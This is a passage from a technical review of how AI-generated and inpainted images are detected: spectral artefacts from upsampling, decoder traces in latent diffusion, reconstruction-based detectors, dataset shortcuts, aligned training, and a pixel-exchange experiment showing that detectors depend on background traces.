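In photographs, energy falls steadily as frequency rises, roughly as a power of the frequency. Transposed convolution left too much energy at high frequencies, while interpolation, which fills the gaps between pixels with copied or averaged values, left too little. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) reports a similar loss of high-frequency energy in real image patches rebuilt by a latent autoencoder.

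A standard classifier using this curve separated high-resolution generated faces from real ones with 100 per cent accuracy, even with only 20 labelled pictures for training and testing combined. On FaceForensics++, a collection of face-swap videos with faces about 80 pixels wide, it reached 85 per cent for single frames. The perfect score may partly reflect differences in processing, because the real and generated high-resolution faces came from different collections. The curve also discards periodicity, so it can show that a picture has too much fine detail but not that the detail repeats. In a 1,024-pixel picture, a peak with a period of 4 pixels shares its ring with about 1,600 other points, so it hardly affects the total.

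Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, kept the full two-dimensional spectrum, computed with the cosine transform that JPEG also uses. A linear classifier trained on this spectrum separated StyleGAN faces from the photographs in StyleGAN's training set with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.8 per cent on pixels. The frequency pattern remained even though StyleGAN does not use plain transposed convolution and so leaves no visible checkerboard.

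To test whether smoother upsampling would remove the periodic pattern, the team trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom pictures at 256×256. The linear classifier reached 98.2 per cent accuracy when the generator copied the nearest value, 86.0 per cent with bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of adjacent values), and 84.2 per cent with a wider smoothing filter. Even with the wider filter, the frequencies that most influenced the classifier formed a grid. A small nonlinear network still separated the output of all three versions from photographs perfectly.

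*Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces neighbouring pixel relationships (NPR), a method that works directly on pixels. It divides the picture into 2×2 blocks and subtracts the top-left pixel's value from all four. A block with the values 120, 122, 119 and 121 becomes 0, 2, −1 and 1. The reasoning is that an upsampling step that doubles the width and height produces each block from closely related values, and later convolutions treat every block alike, so the differences should preserve some of the relationship. A small network then learns to detect generated images from these differences.

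The NPR detector, trained only on four categories of pictures from one GAN, ProGAN, averaged 92.2 per cent accuracy across test sets from 28 generators, including diffusion models. Its accuracy was lower on the most realistic images, at 77.4 per cent for Midjourney and 80.7 per cent for DALL·E. A camera also calculates most of its colour values from nearby pixels, so NPR has to distinguish the resulting dependence between neighbouring pixels from the dependence that a generator creates.

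*EviDet*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), criticises NPR for looking for the trace in only one spatial form and at only one scale. If a generator uses a different upsampling operator, or refines its output more after the last doubling of resolution, the differences within 2×2 blocks may no longer look as they did in training. In that paper's comparison, NPR's accuracy is 79.3 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 71.4 per cent for the newer Flux.1.

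NPR did much worse in a second retest. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the published version on nine collections and measured an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on real and on generated pictures) of 45.4 per cent. Without one collection on which NPR scored 2.9 per cent, the average is still only 50.8, about chance. New generators cannot fully explain the low scores, because Li and colleagues measured 58.7 per cent on ProGAN pictures, which NPR had trained on, where Tan and colleagues had reported 99.8. It seems more likely that the two teams cropped, resized or compressed their test pictures differently, any of which would affect a detector of two-pixel patterns.

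### Can a generator avoid the trace?

Frank and colleagues expected their method to keep working because every GAN has to turn a small code into a large picture. But the balance condition suggests that a generator could do this without leaving much of a trace, and two groups tried to build such a generator.

Durall and colleagues changed the training objective. To the generator's usual loss they added a penalty,

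L = L_generator + λ · L_spectral,

where the second term grows as the radial curve of a generated picture departs from the average curve of 1,000 photographs, and λ sets its weight. In a small autoencoder, one 3×3 convolution after the upsampling step could not correct the curve however large λ was, while three 5×5 convolutions largely could. The team therefore put three 5×5 convolutions at the end of its GANs as well, and the curves then matched those of photographs.

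Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, changed only the last upsampling step. Earlier grids are too coarse to hold the highest frequencies, so they reasoned that the excess high-frequency energy must come from this step. They trained three GANs with the same architecture but different objectives on 128×128-pixel celebrity faces. For the last upsampling step, each GAN inserted zeros, copied the nearest value or interpolated, then applied one or three convolutions. All 15 versions that inserted zeros had too much high-frequency energy. Of the 24 that copied or interpolated, 22 avoided the excess, and image quality was comparable.

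This also casts doubt on the spectral penalty. Chandrasegaran and colleagues noticed that the published code for the penalty used nearest-value copying in the last step, followed by the three 5×5 convolutions. That layout corrected the curve even without the penalty. Frank and colleagues had tried their own spectral penalty, but either it had no effect or the training collapsed.

Changing the last step also defeated an existing detector, which Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained on pictures from the original GANs using three measurements from the high-frequency end of the curve. It caught between 67.7 and 99.9 per cent of the faces from the versions that inserted zeros, but less than 0.5 per cent of those from all the others. The results were less clear-cut for StarGAN, which edits existing pictures. Nearest-value copying left a high-frequency excess in its pictures, and the detector still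 caught 52 per cent of them, but it caught none with bilinear interpolation.

A developer can avoid the broad excess of fine detail by replacing one layer, with no apparent drawback. The periodic pattern is harder to remove. Frank and colleagues' StyleGAN versions copied or interpolated values at every doubling of resolution, and a classifier trained on their pictures still found a grid of frequencies that marked them as generated. The detector that failed on the altered GANs had not been trained on their output, so its failure does not show that their pictures were free of traces. Still, the pattern is not mathematically inevitable. It depends on how well later filters remove the copies of the spectrum that upsampling creates, and these filters differ between generators.

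### Peaks in current generators

Spectral peaks are still common. Mandelli and colleagues say they typically occur at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and show strong peaks in the average spectra of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, arranged differently for each generator. They used only uncompressed pictures because JPEG adds its own eight-pixel grid and resizing adds interpolation patterns.

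*Mi-Ripple* (2026), a study of pictures that pass repeatedly through AI editing tools, found a horizontal period of six pixels in the output of the editor Qwen. The pattern appeared after each of ten successive edits and did not grow stronger. Doubling alone produces periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it cannot account for a period of 6. A resizing step after generation could explain it, since shrinking a picture to three quarters of its size turns a period of 8 into a period of 6.

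Whether the pattern appears can also depend on the output size. Through one access channel, *Mi-Ripple* found no periodic pattern in any of 20 pictures at 1280×720, but found one in all six at 1536×1024. An analyst who has reference pictures from the right model but in the wrong size could therefore look for a trace that is absent from the picture under examination. The measure is also not specific to generated pictures. Its median was 1.73 for photographs and between 4.13 and 4.61 for three generation sources, but one photograph with JPEG blocks and repeated structures in the scene reached 3.12.

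### The rise at the end of the spectrum

In 2026 Li and colleagues described another trace in the radial curve, which they call spectral tail uplift. The total amount of fine detail is a poor guide, because some generators produce too much and others too little. But in their measurements, the curves of generated pictures fell as those of photographs do and then turned upwards close to the highest frequency. They measured the size of the turn as

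Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ), with the minimum taken over ρ ≥ ρ₀.

Here S is the average energy on a ring, ρ is the frequency on a scale where 1 is the end of the curve, and ρ₀ marks where the tail begins. If the curve falls all the way, its minimum is at ρ = 1 and Δ is zero. A Δ of 0.14 means the energy at the end is about 1.4 times the minimum (10^0.14).

The team got that value by passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Pink noise, a random signal whose energy falls with frequency like that of a photograph, gave 0.12. Removing the activation functions but keeping the trained weights lowered the two values to 0.00 and 0.01. Keeping the activation functions but replacing the trained weights with random ones gave 0.06 and 0.04. Eight other autoencoders and similar networks behaved similarly, and the rise was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60.

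The upsampling layers stayed in place throughout, so they do not produce the rise by themselves in these networks. Li and colleagues attribute it to the new frequencies that activation functions create. They prove that if an activation function is a polynomial of degree d and the highest frequency in its input is M, the output contains the frequency dM. The next layer can raise the frequency again, and the trained filters determine how much of this energy remains.

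The proof leaves out the pixel grid, which is a serious gap. Within a few layers, the predicted frequencies exceed what any grid can represent and fold back to lower ones, as in StyleGAN2's aliasing. The theorem therefore explains where new frequencies come from but not why the energy collects at the very end of the curve. Li and colleagues present it as a simplified model of the mechanism, not a complete account of a generator.

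Δ is also not a detector yet. It can never be negative, so random ripples in the curve of a single picture push it above zero even for a photograph, and the team used it only for comparisons. Their detector takes pixels as input and uses the spectrum only during training. Information from the top tenth of the frequency range raised its balanced accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while a band three times as wide that stopped short of the top added only 0.3. The end of the curve evidently contains useful information, but the final detector no longer receives the spectrum, so these results don't show how much it relies on the rise.

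### Removing the peaks

Mandelli and colleagues tested whether detectors need the spectral peaks. They transformed each picture, set the frequencies on a regular grid to zero, and transformed it back. For a pattern with period P, the grid contains all frequencies (n/P, m/P) except (0, 0), which holds the overall brightness. The grid has 63 points for P = 8 and 255 for P = 16, and the larger grid includes the smaller one. Because energy remained around the exact positions, they zeroed a small disc around each point. They then restored the original brightness range and rounded the values to 8 bits.

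The team tested seven published deep-learning detectors and its own filter-based detector on 1,000 pictures from each of eight generators. The filter-based detector uses only the average energy at the grid frequencies and came in two versions, for periods 8 and 16. Two of the deep-learning detectors caught fewer than 70 per cent of the fakes on average even before the removal, so the team dropped them from the analysis of generated pictures. It also left out any generator on which a deep-learning detector had caught fewer than 70 per cent before the removal.

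The table shows the percentage of pictures flagged before and after the period-8 grid was removed. The percentages after removal are calculated from the relative changes that Mandelli and colleagues report. The two learned detectors in the table are the one that Corvi and colleagues published in 2022, whose results changed most, and the one that had the best results before the removal.

| Generator | Peak-only detector (period 8) | Corvi and colleagues | Best learned detector |
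|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 99 → 5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Flux.1 | 64 → 1 | 73 → 1 | 100 → 100 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100 → 81 | 93 → 43 | 100 → 100 |
| Leonardo AI | 100 → 48 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Midjourney | 100 → 1 | 84 → 12 | 98 → 90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59 → 0 | 100 → 20 | 100 → 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 54 → 0 | left out | 100 → 100 |
| Starry AI | 30 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

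With the grid frequencies masked, the peak-only detector failed on six of the eight generators, as expected. Its remaining detections for Flux 1.1 Pro and Leonardo AI suggest that the mask did not remove all the energy at those frequencies. When the mask covered only the period-8 grid, the period-16 version of the detector lost none of its detections on Flux 1.1 Pro and 15 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the period-16 mask, it lost 75 per cent and 100 per cent respectively, so much of the pattern in these two generators' images must repeat every 16 pixels.

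Four of the five learned detectors changed little, with average results ranging from a loss of 11 per cent of detections to a gain of 2 per cent, but the detector of Corvi and colleagues lost 45 per cent. The larger mask for period 16 had more effect. Under it, one detector lost 26 per cent on average and 83 per cent on Flux.1, and the best learned detector lost 47 per cent on Midjourney. Two of the five stayed within 10 per cent of their original averages under both masks and never lost more than 16 per cent on any generator.

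Mandelli and colleagues also removed the peaks from laundered pictures (real photographs passed through an autoencoder). The period-8 version of the peak-only detector lost 61 per cent of its detections with the smaller mask, as one would expect. But three learned detectors flagged more pictures than before, one of them 136 per cent more. The mask itself may leave marks that these detectors classify as signs of generation. The experiments did not test this by applying the mask to untouched photographs.

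The losses were small probably because developers often compress and resize their training pictures so that a detector can handle files from the internet. This hides the peaks or mixes them with others, so the detector learns to use other cues. The experiment shows that most of the detectors can do without peaks, but they may still use them, since a detector with several cues can lose one and still give the same result.

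This undermines a common explanation, in which an analyst reports that a detector flagged a picture and shows the peaks in the picture's spectrum as the reason. Both observations may be correct but unrelated. To connect them, the analyst would have to remove the peaks from that picture and show that the detector's score falls, while controlling for the effects of the removal itself. *EviDet* uses a similar requirement in training, where highlighted patches count as evidence only if suppressing them lowers the score for a fake.

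Without such a test, an examiner should report the peaks and the detector's score as separate findings. They may be stronger evidence that way, since methods that respond to different properties of a picture can support each other. But the two findings can also share a source of error, since a laundered photograph can have peaks and be flagged by a learned detector.

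## What the decoder leaves in images from latent diffusion

A laundered photograph, which has been through an autoencoder but not through any diffusion step, shows how much of a generated image's trace comes from the decoder alone. For example, the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduces a 512×512 colour photograph from 786,432 numbers (512 × 512 × 3) to 16,384 (a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position). The decoder then has to rebuild every pixel from one forty-eighth as many numbers. The copy looks the same as the original, but its pixels come from the same upsampling steps, activation functions and filters as those of a generated picture.

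Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested several published detectors on such copies in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. The detector of Corvi and colleagues flagged 1 per cent of the untouched photographs and 91 per cent of the copies. DDA, which was trained on copies of this kind, flagged 94 per cent. C2P-CLIP, which relies more on a picture's content, still flagged 68 per cent, although the copies contained no generated content.

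### Why noise does not survive

Nebioglu and colleagues explain the change with a short argument about variance. They treat a photograph as x = s + n, where s is the scene and n is sensor noise, and write z for the code that the encoder produces. If training minimises the squared error between a photograph and its copy, the decoder's best output is the average of all photographs that share the same code, E[x | z]. The law of total variance splits the variance of x into two parts:

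Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The first part is the variance of the copies. The second is the variation among photographs with the same code, which the copies lack. If the code carries no information about the noise, all of the noise's variance is in the second part and is missing from the copies.

Suppose a grey wall has a true brightness of 100 and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the code records only the 100, the decoder minimizes its mean squared error by outputting a flat 100, which gives an error of 4. It could add new noise of the same strength to look more like a photograph, but the new noise would not match the old, and the error would double to 8.

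Because the Fourier transform is linear, the same split applies to each spatial frequency ω. The energy of the copy therefore cannot exceed that of the photograph,

S_copy(ω) ≤ S_photo(ω),

and the gap is widest at high frequencies, where noise makes up most of the signal. The PRNU pattern of the camera's sensor should vanish too. Nebioglu and colleagues found that it did when a latent diffusion model inpainted part of a photograph, because the decoder recomputes the whole picture.

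The argument assumes that squared error dominates the training and that the code is roughly independent of the noise, but neither assumption holds exactly. Developers also train modern autoencoders with a perceptual loss, which compares features from an image classifier, and an adversarial loss like that of a GAN. The adversarial loss can lead the decoder to invent texture that squared error penalises. A larger code, such as that of the generator FLUX.1, which stores 16 numbers at each position instead of four, might also retain some noise.

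Nebioglu and colleagues offer some evidence that the loss persists anyway. Photographs with more fine detail had larger reconstruction errors, and the correlation was about 0.94 for each of the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1. But fine detail includes hair and leaves as well as noise, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of noise. The argument also covers only what the decoder fails to reproduce, not the energy that the network adds, such as the spectral peaks and the rise at the end of the spectrum.

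To find out which stage of the generator causes the trace, the team measured how far the spectrum of the unedited background in inpainted photographs had moved from the original. Encoding and decoding alone moved it by 17.9 on their scale. Adding the denoiser, with the code held fixed, raised the distance to 18.2, and the full inpainting process raised it to 18.4. The autoencoder thus accounts for 97.3 per cent of the total shift (17.9/18.4), and the denoiser for another 1.6 per cent.

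This split applies to the background, where the denoiser does almost nothing. In a fully generated picture, the denoiser generates all the content, so its share of the trace could be larger. The team calls the result a variance decomposition, but the shares are ratios of distances, which need not add up as variances do.

### Detection by reconstruction

If one round trip removes what the decoder cannot reproduce, a second removes little more. In the example of the wall, the first copy differs from the photograph by a mean squared error of 4, but a copy of that copy would be identical to it. A generated image has already come out of the decoder once, so it should behave like the first copy. An analyst can therefore pass a suspect image through a candidate model and measure how much it changes. A small change suggests that the image came from that model or a similar one.

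Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, used a whole diffusion model for the reconstruction. Their method first runs the model's steps in reverse to turn the image into noise (I), then runs them forwards to turn the noise back into an image (R), with 20 steps each way. It keeps the absolute difference at every pixel,

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|,

and a trained classifier decides whether this difference image looks like that of a real or a generated picture. The method needs one diffusion model and a set of generated images for training, but neither has to come from the suspect generator. With ADM, a model that denoises pixels directly, it reached an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent on images from eight diffusion models.

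The result did not hold up when *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) tested the published classifier on images from seven other generators and versions. The classifier labelled almost every image as generated, including the real photographs. Its average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, was between 0.46 and 0.51, where chance would give about 0.5 if real and fake images were equally common.

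Ricker and colleagues traced the problem to file formats. In the published data, the difference images of real pictures were JPEG files, while those of generated pictures were lossless PNG files. When the team converted the PNG files to JPEG at the same quality, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 50. In the original paper, a classifier trained on diffusion images also reached 99.9 per cent on images from StyleGAN, though there is no particular reason to expect a diffusion model to reconstruct those images well. A difference in file format could explain that score.

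AEROBLADE, the method that Ricker and colleagues propose instead, leaves out the denoiser and the classifier. It passes the image through the autoencoders of several generators and keeps the smallest error:

Δ(x) = min over i of d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

Eᵢ and Dᵢ are the encoder and decoder of generator i. The distance d compares how an image classifier's early layers respond to the original and to the copy. The method needs no training, but it works best with the generator's own autoencoder. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with its own autoencoder and 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's. Using all three available autoencoders, AEROBLADE detected between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the images from each of the seven generators, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. These generators included three versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder is not public but seems to resemble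 Stable Diffusion 2's.

Ricker and colleagues also tested reconstruction with the denoiser included. Adding one or two of its 50 steps made almost no difference to detection, and adding more made it worse, even with the correct model. Because this test used fully generated pictures, it is stronger evidence than the background measurements that the decoder is the main source of the usable trace. But extra steps also add errors. *LaRE²* (2024) points out that errors can accumulate over the many steps of DIRE, so a poor reconstruction may reflect the procedure rather than the picture. DIRE also took more than two seconds per image on the graphics card used in that paper.

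AEROBLADE can misclassify a blurred photograph as generated. As the variance argument implies, a picture with little fine detail loses little in the round trip, whether it is real or generated. Ricker and colleagues found that plain areas had small errors in both kinds of image, and that the two clearly differed only in detailed areas.

Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, confirmed this. At a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of real photographs, AEROBLADE flagged 48 per cent of those Pandey had slightly blurred. It detected 56.8 per cent of the fakes in GenImage (eight generators) and 8.9 per cent of those in Synthbuster (nine generators).

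Missing autoencoders cannot fully explain the Synthbuster result. AEROBLADE had the autoencoder family used by three of Synthbuster's generators, all versions of Stable Diffusion. Even if every detection came from these three, the method would have caught only about 27 per cent of their images. Pandey saved every picture as a high-quality JPEG and gave AEROBLADE a crop of at most 256×256 pixels, which may have made it miss some generated images.

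### One version of one decoder

Pandey's own measure is harder to fool with blur. DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, turns the image x and its copy R(x) into lists of features φ, and the score is

s(x) = −log(1 − cos(φ(x), φ(R(x)))).

A high score means that the features barely changed. On GenImage, features from layer 16 gave an AUC of 0.78, while those from the final layer gave 0.52, close to chance. Blurred photographs scored as less likely to be generated than sharp ones, so soft photographs are less likely to be flagged by mistake, but blurring a generated image can also prevent its detection.

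Pandey used this score to test eight autoencoders on 200 Synthbuster images per generator and, for comparison, 200 photographs shrunk to the same sizes. The table gives the percentage of generated images detected at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the photographs.

| Generator | How it produces pixels | Own decoder | Best other autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | Convolutional decoder | 99.5 | 21.0 |
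| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Convolutional decoder | 99.0 | 26.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Convolutional decoder | 95.0 | 41.0 |
| SDXL | Convolutional decoder | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| DALL·E 3 | Diffusion decoder | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| DALL·E 2 | Denoises pixels directly | none | 44.0 |
| GLIDE | Denoises pixels directly | none | 41.5 |
| Midjourney v5 | Not public | unknown | 91.0 |
| Firefly | Not public | unknown | 8.5 |

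The autoencoder used for detection has to match the generator's very closely. SDXL's official repository holds two versions of its autoencoder with slightly different weights. Testing with one version detected 7 per cent of the SDXL images, and testing with the other detected 100 per cent. Pandey looked for the second version only after the first had failed, so the result does not confirm a prediction made in advance. But the second version detected at most 23.5 per cent of any other generator's images, which makes a chance match unlikely.

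The choice of comparison photographs also affects the result. When Pandey replaced the shrunken photographs with full-resolution crops, images from each of the four Stable Diffusion models still matched that model's own decoder best. But the wrong autoencoder could now also do well. The older SDXL version detected 81 per cent of the Stable Diffusion 2 images. A small change under one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the image came from its decoder. The analyst has to show that the image changes less than suitable photographs do, and less than it does under other autoencoders.

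### Datasets that give the answer away

The differences in file format that affected DIRE are a common problem. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from JPEG compression and image size. GenImage stores real pictures as JPEGs and fakes as PNGs, and the fakes come in only a few sizes. Removing these differences made the detectors much more robust to compression and substantially changed how well they recognised images from other generators.

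Pandey found an even simpler clue in Chameleon, a collection of web images that researchers use as a hard test. All 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A rule that checks only the width would catch 99.99 per cent of the generated images and flag none of the real ones.

However, a detector does not necessarily use a shortcut that its data contain. The detectors that Pandey tested resize or crop their input, and removing the size difference lowered their scores by less than 4 percentage points. Researchers can check for such effects by splitting their results, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does when it reports the AUC separately for collections of compressed and uncompressed photographs.

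The method used to match image sizes can also change which detector scores higher. On Synthbuster, Pandey compared a detector trained only on real photographs and their autoencoder copies with one trained on 162,000 generated images. The first led by 4.4 points when the real photographs were shrunk to the size of the fakes but trailed by 9.7 points when they were cropped.

### Training on a photograph and its own copy

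Aligned training avoids these shortcuts by making the fakes from the real images. Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, pair each real image x, labelled real, with its reconstruction D(E(x)), labelled fake. Both show the same scene at the same size and in the same format, so the classifier has to learn what the autoencoder changed. They also trained a detector using computer-rendered textures in place of photographs as the real images, to show that the difference within each pair matters more than the content.

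Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) extended the idea with B-Free, described in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. B-Free uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to inpaint real photographs as well as to reconstruct them, so some of its training fakes also contain diffusion-generated content. The training set holds 51,000 real photographs and 309,000 altered versions, according to *DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025).

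Dual Data Alignment (DDA) makes the pairs even more alike by matching the high frequencies of the copy to those of the original and mixing pixels from the two. Without a correction like this, a detector can learn to treat missing fine detail as a sign that an image is fake. Pandey dealt with this by adding blurred photographs to the training set and labelling them real. When Pandey left them out, the share of soft GenImage photographs that the detector wrongly flagged rose from 5.0 to 29.8 per cent.

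With the blurred photographs included, a detector trained on 5,000 real photographs and their copies caught 87.5 per cent of the GenImage fakes at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The detector trained on 162,000 generated images caught 85.3 per cent.

But aligned training does not distinguish processed images from generated ones. Laundered photographs are labelled fake, so DDA is behaving as trained when it flags 94 per cent of them. In Pandey's experiments, by contrast, detectors trained on generated images flagged only 15 to 25 per cent of the autoencoder copies. Doi and colleagues instead trained their network with three classes (real, decoded but otherwise unchanged, and inpainted), which modestly improved its ability to locate edits.

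### How closely training ties a detector to its decoder

A detector given aligned training on one autoencoder may perform poorly on images from others. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method of Rajan and colleagues with the autoencoders of several generators. Each detector recognised images from generators that shared its autoencoder but performed poorly on the rest. Pandey saw a milder effect after switching to the original Stable Diffusion 1 decoder to make the training copies. Detection of Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 images rose by 5 to 8 points, while detection of Stable Diffusion 2 images fell by about 2.

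Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, call this limitation artefact bias. In their tests, DDA had an average balanced accuracy of 90.0 per cent on diffusion models but 72.5 per cent on GANs. The detector of Rajan and colleagues had 75.1 per cent on diffusion models and 64.8 per cent on GANs. To reduce the bias, they add a second set of aligned fakes, made by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again with SRGAN, a GAN built to enlarge images.

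Mixing the two kinds of fakes in one training set worked less well, apparently because the two tasks often changed the network's weights in unrelated or opposing directions. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore trained a separate detector on each kind and then combined the detectors. With the same underlying vision network as DDA, the combination reached 92.2 per cent on diffusion models and 89.8 per cent on GANs.

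Accuracy depends on the vision network as well as the choice of training fakes. When Li, Yang and colleagues replaced DDA's DINOv2 network with the newer DINOv3, its accuracy on GAN images rose from 72.5 to 89.2 per cent without any SRGAN fakes in training. Better general features evidently made up for most of what the training data lacked. Even the DINOv2 version, trained on copies from the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder, reached 93.0 per cent on images from FLUX, which has a different autoencoder. A trained detector can therefore recognise traces that several decoders share, whereas the reconstruction score depends heavily on the exact decoder.

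### Generators with another decoder or none

Models that denoise pixels directly, such as those in the 2026 survey by Yan and colleagues, have no autoencoder that a detector can use to reconstruct their images. An analyst can expect results similar to those for older models of this type. No autoencoder in Pandey's set detected more than 44 per cent of the images from DALL·E 2 or GLIDE. In the tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, the detector of Rajan and colleagues scored 86.6 per cent on SDXL but only 63.1 per cent on ADM and a near-chance 51.3 per cent on GLIDE. In the same tests, DDA scored 88.0 per cent on ADM and 84.7 per cent on GLIDE.

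Some detectors catch such images for reasons unrelated to a decoder. Pandey's trained detector found 93.7 per cent of the DALL·E 2 images when the comparison photographs were shrunk and 78.3 per cent when they were cropped. It also caught 84 per cent of the images from BigGAN, a GAN without an autoencoder, even though the round trip changes those images at least as much as it changes photographs. Pandey attributes these detections to other differences the classifier had learned.

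Among four inpainting methods, the detector of Corvi and colleagues was more accurate the more the method had altered the background. Its accuracy was 95.1 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7 for SDXL, 88.2 for FLUX.1 and 54.8 for RePaint, which works on pixels. Nebioglu and colleagues expect newer pixel-space models such as PixelDiT to fall between FLUX.1 and RePaint, but they did not test PixelDiT. RePaint is a poor guide to fully generated pictures because it keeps the original pixels outside the edited region, which make up most of the photograph.

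Autoregressive generators predict the entries of a compressed code one after another instead of removing noise from it. Many of them use a convolutional decoder, so detection by reconstruction should in principle work on their images. Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini are generators of this type, and their codes are discrete, so each entry comes from a fixed list. Kandinsky 2.1, a diffusion model, also has an autoencoder with discrete codes, and AEROBLADE detected its images with an average precision of 0.999. This result supports the method for decoders of discrete codes, but not for autoregressive generation itself.

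DALL·E 3 is harder to test by reconstruction. It uses the same compressed space as Stable Diffusion but decodes to pixels with its own small diffusion model, and reconstruction with the released version of that decoder detected only 34.5 per cent of its images. Pandey suggests that the random noise added in each of the decoder's two steps prevents it from reproducing an image exactly, but did not test this. The online service may also have used a different version of the decoder. DDA nevertheless reached 94.9 per cent on DALL·E 3 in tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, so the images carry usable traces.

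Decoders may also become more varied. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) improves image quality by retraining the decoder for each generator and denoising procedure. Retraining on just 1,000 stored codes or 500 real images brings much of the benefit. A decoder retrained for one generator made another generator's images worse, so developers who adopt the method would need many separate versions. Nobody appears to have tested how such retraining affects reconstruction-based detection, but the two versions of the SDXL autoencoder suggest that even a small change in the weights could make a publicly available copy useless for this kind of detection.

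## Detecting and locating an edit inside a real photograph

When a latent diffusion model inpaints part of a photograph, it adds new content only to the chosen region, but its decoder recomputes every pixel. A detector can therefore flag the picture correctly without using the edited region. If someone adds a knife to a photograph of a crowd, the decoder's trace in the sky or the pavement may be enough to raise the detector's score.

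An examiner could make two claims about this picture: that the file passed through a generative editor, or that a network generated the knife. The evidence available for each depends on how the editor saved its output. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) calls a picture "fully regenerated" if it is the decoder's unaltered output, and "spliced" if the software pasted the new region back into the original photograph, leaving all other pixels unchanged.

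### The pixel-exchange experiment

Nebioglu and colleagues used this difference to find out which pixels detectors depend on. They inpainted photographs and then restored the original pixels outside the edit. If x is the photograph, y the inpainted version and M a mask that is 1 inside the edit and 0 elsewhere, the exchanged picture is

M · y + (1 − M) · x.

This operation, which they call Inpainting Exchange (INP-X), keeps all the generated content but removes the decoder's trace from the background.

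The team built 30,000 matched triplets of an original, an inpainted and an exchanged picture. The photographs came from four datasets of faces, street scenes, indoor scenes and mixed subjects, and three inpainters (Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2) made the edits. The median edit mask covered about 4 per cent of the picture, and 76 per cent of masks covered a fifth or less. Every file went through the same JPEG step, so differences in format could not reveal which type a picture was.

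The table shows results in per cent for equal numbers of authentic and edited pictures, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50. Nebioglu and colleagues tested the two commercial services on 1,000 images each.

| Detector | Accuracy, inpainted | Accuracy, exchanged | Edits caught, inpainted | Edits caught, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4 | 54.8 | 83.4 | 10.2 |
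| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6 | 55.5 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
| Corvi and colleagues | 94.2 | 55.4 | 89.0 | 11.4 |
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 | 97.9 | 19.5 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 | 97.5 | 64.9 |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6 | 56.2 | 66.0 | 38.1 |

The losses came from missed edits. False positives hardly changed and were rare for every detector in the table except C2P-CLIP, which wrongly flagged about a quarter of the authentic photographs. Hive's published precision implies that it flagged about 0.6 per cent of the authentic photographs, compared with 10.2 per cent of the exchanged pictures. A flag from Hive is therefore still evidence of an edit, but a clean result is almost no evidence that a photograph is authentic, because Hive passed 90 per cent of the exchanged pictures as well as 99 per cent of the authentic ones.

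B-Free, whose training included inpainted photographs, did best overall but missed many small edits. It detected only 56 per cent of the exchanged edits whose masks covered up to a fifth of the picture. For masks covering up to 5 per cent, its detection rate fell from 95 to 51 per cent, although the generated region was the same in both versions. For masks covering more than 40 per cent, the rate fell only from 100 to 99 per cent.

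Nebioglu and colleagues describe B-Free's 51 per cent detection rate as chance, which is too harsh. B-Free wrongly flags only about 2 per cent of authentic photographs, and a detector that flagged images at random at that rate would catch about 2 per cent of the edits. B-Free evidently gets some information from the generated content, even in small regions, but it still misses about half of those edits.

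### Isolating the cause

Exchanging the pixels restores the background, but it also creates a seam and an unusual mixture of camera pixels and decoded pixels, either of which could have disrupted detection. To separate these effects, the team reversed the exchange, putting the original pixels back inside the mask and keeping the decoded background. These pictures had a seam but no generated content, yet the detector of Corvi and colleagues flagged 88 per cent of them, compared with 89 per cent for ordinary inpainting. It flagged 11 per cent of pictures with generated content and the original background.

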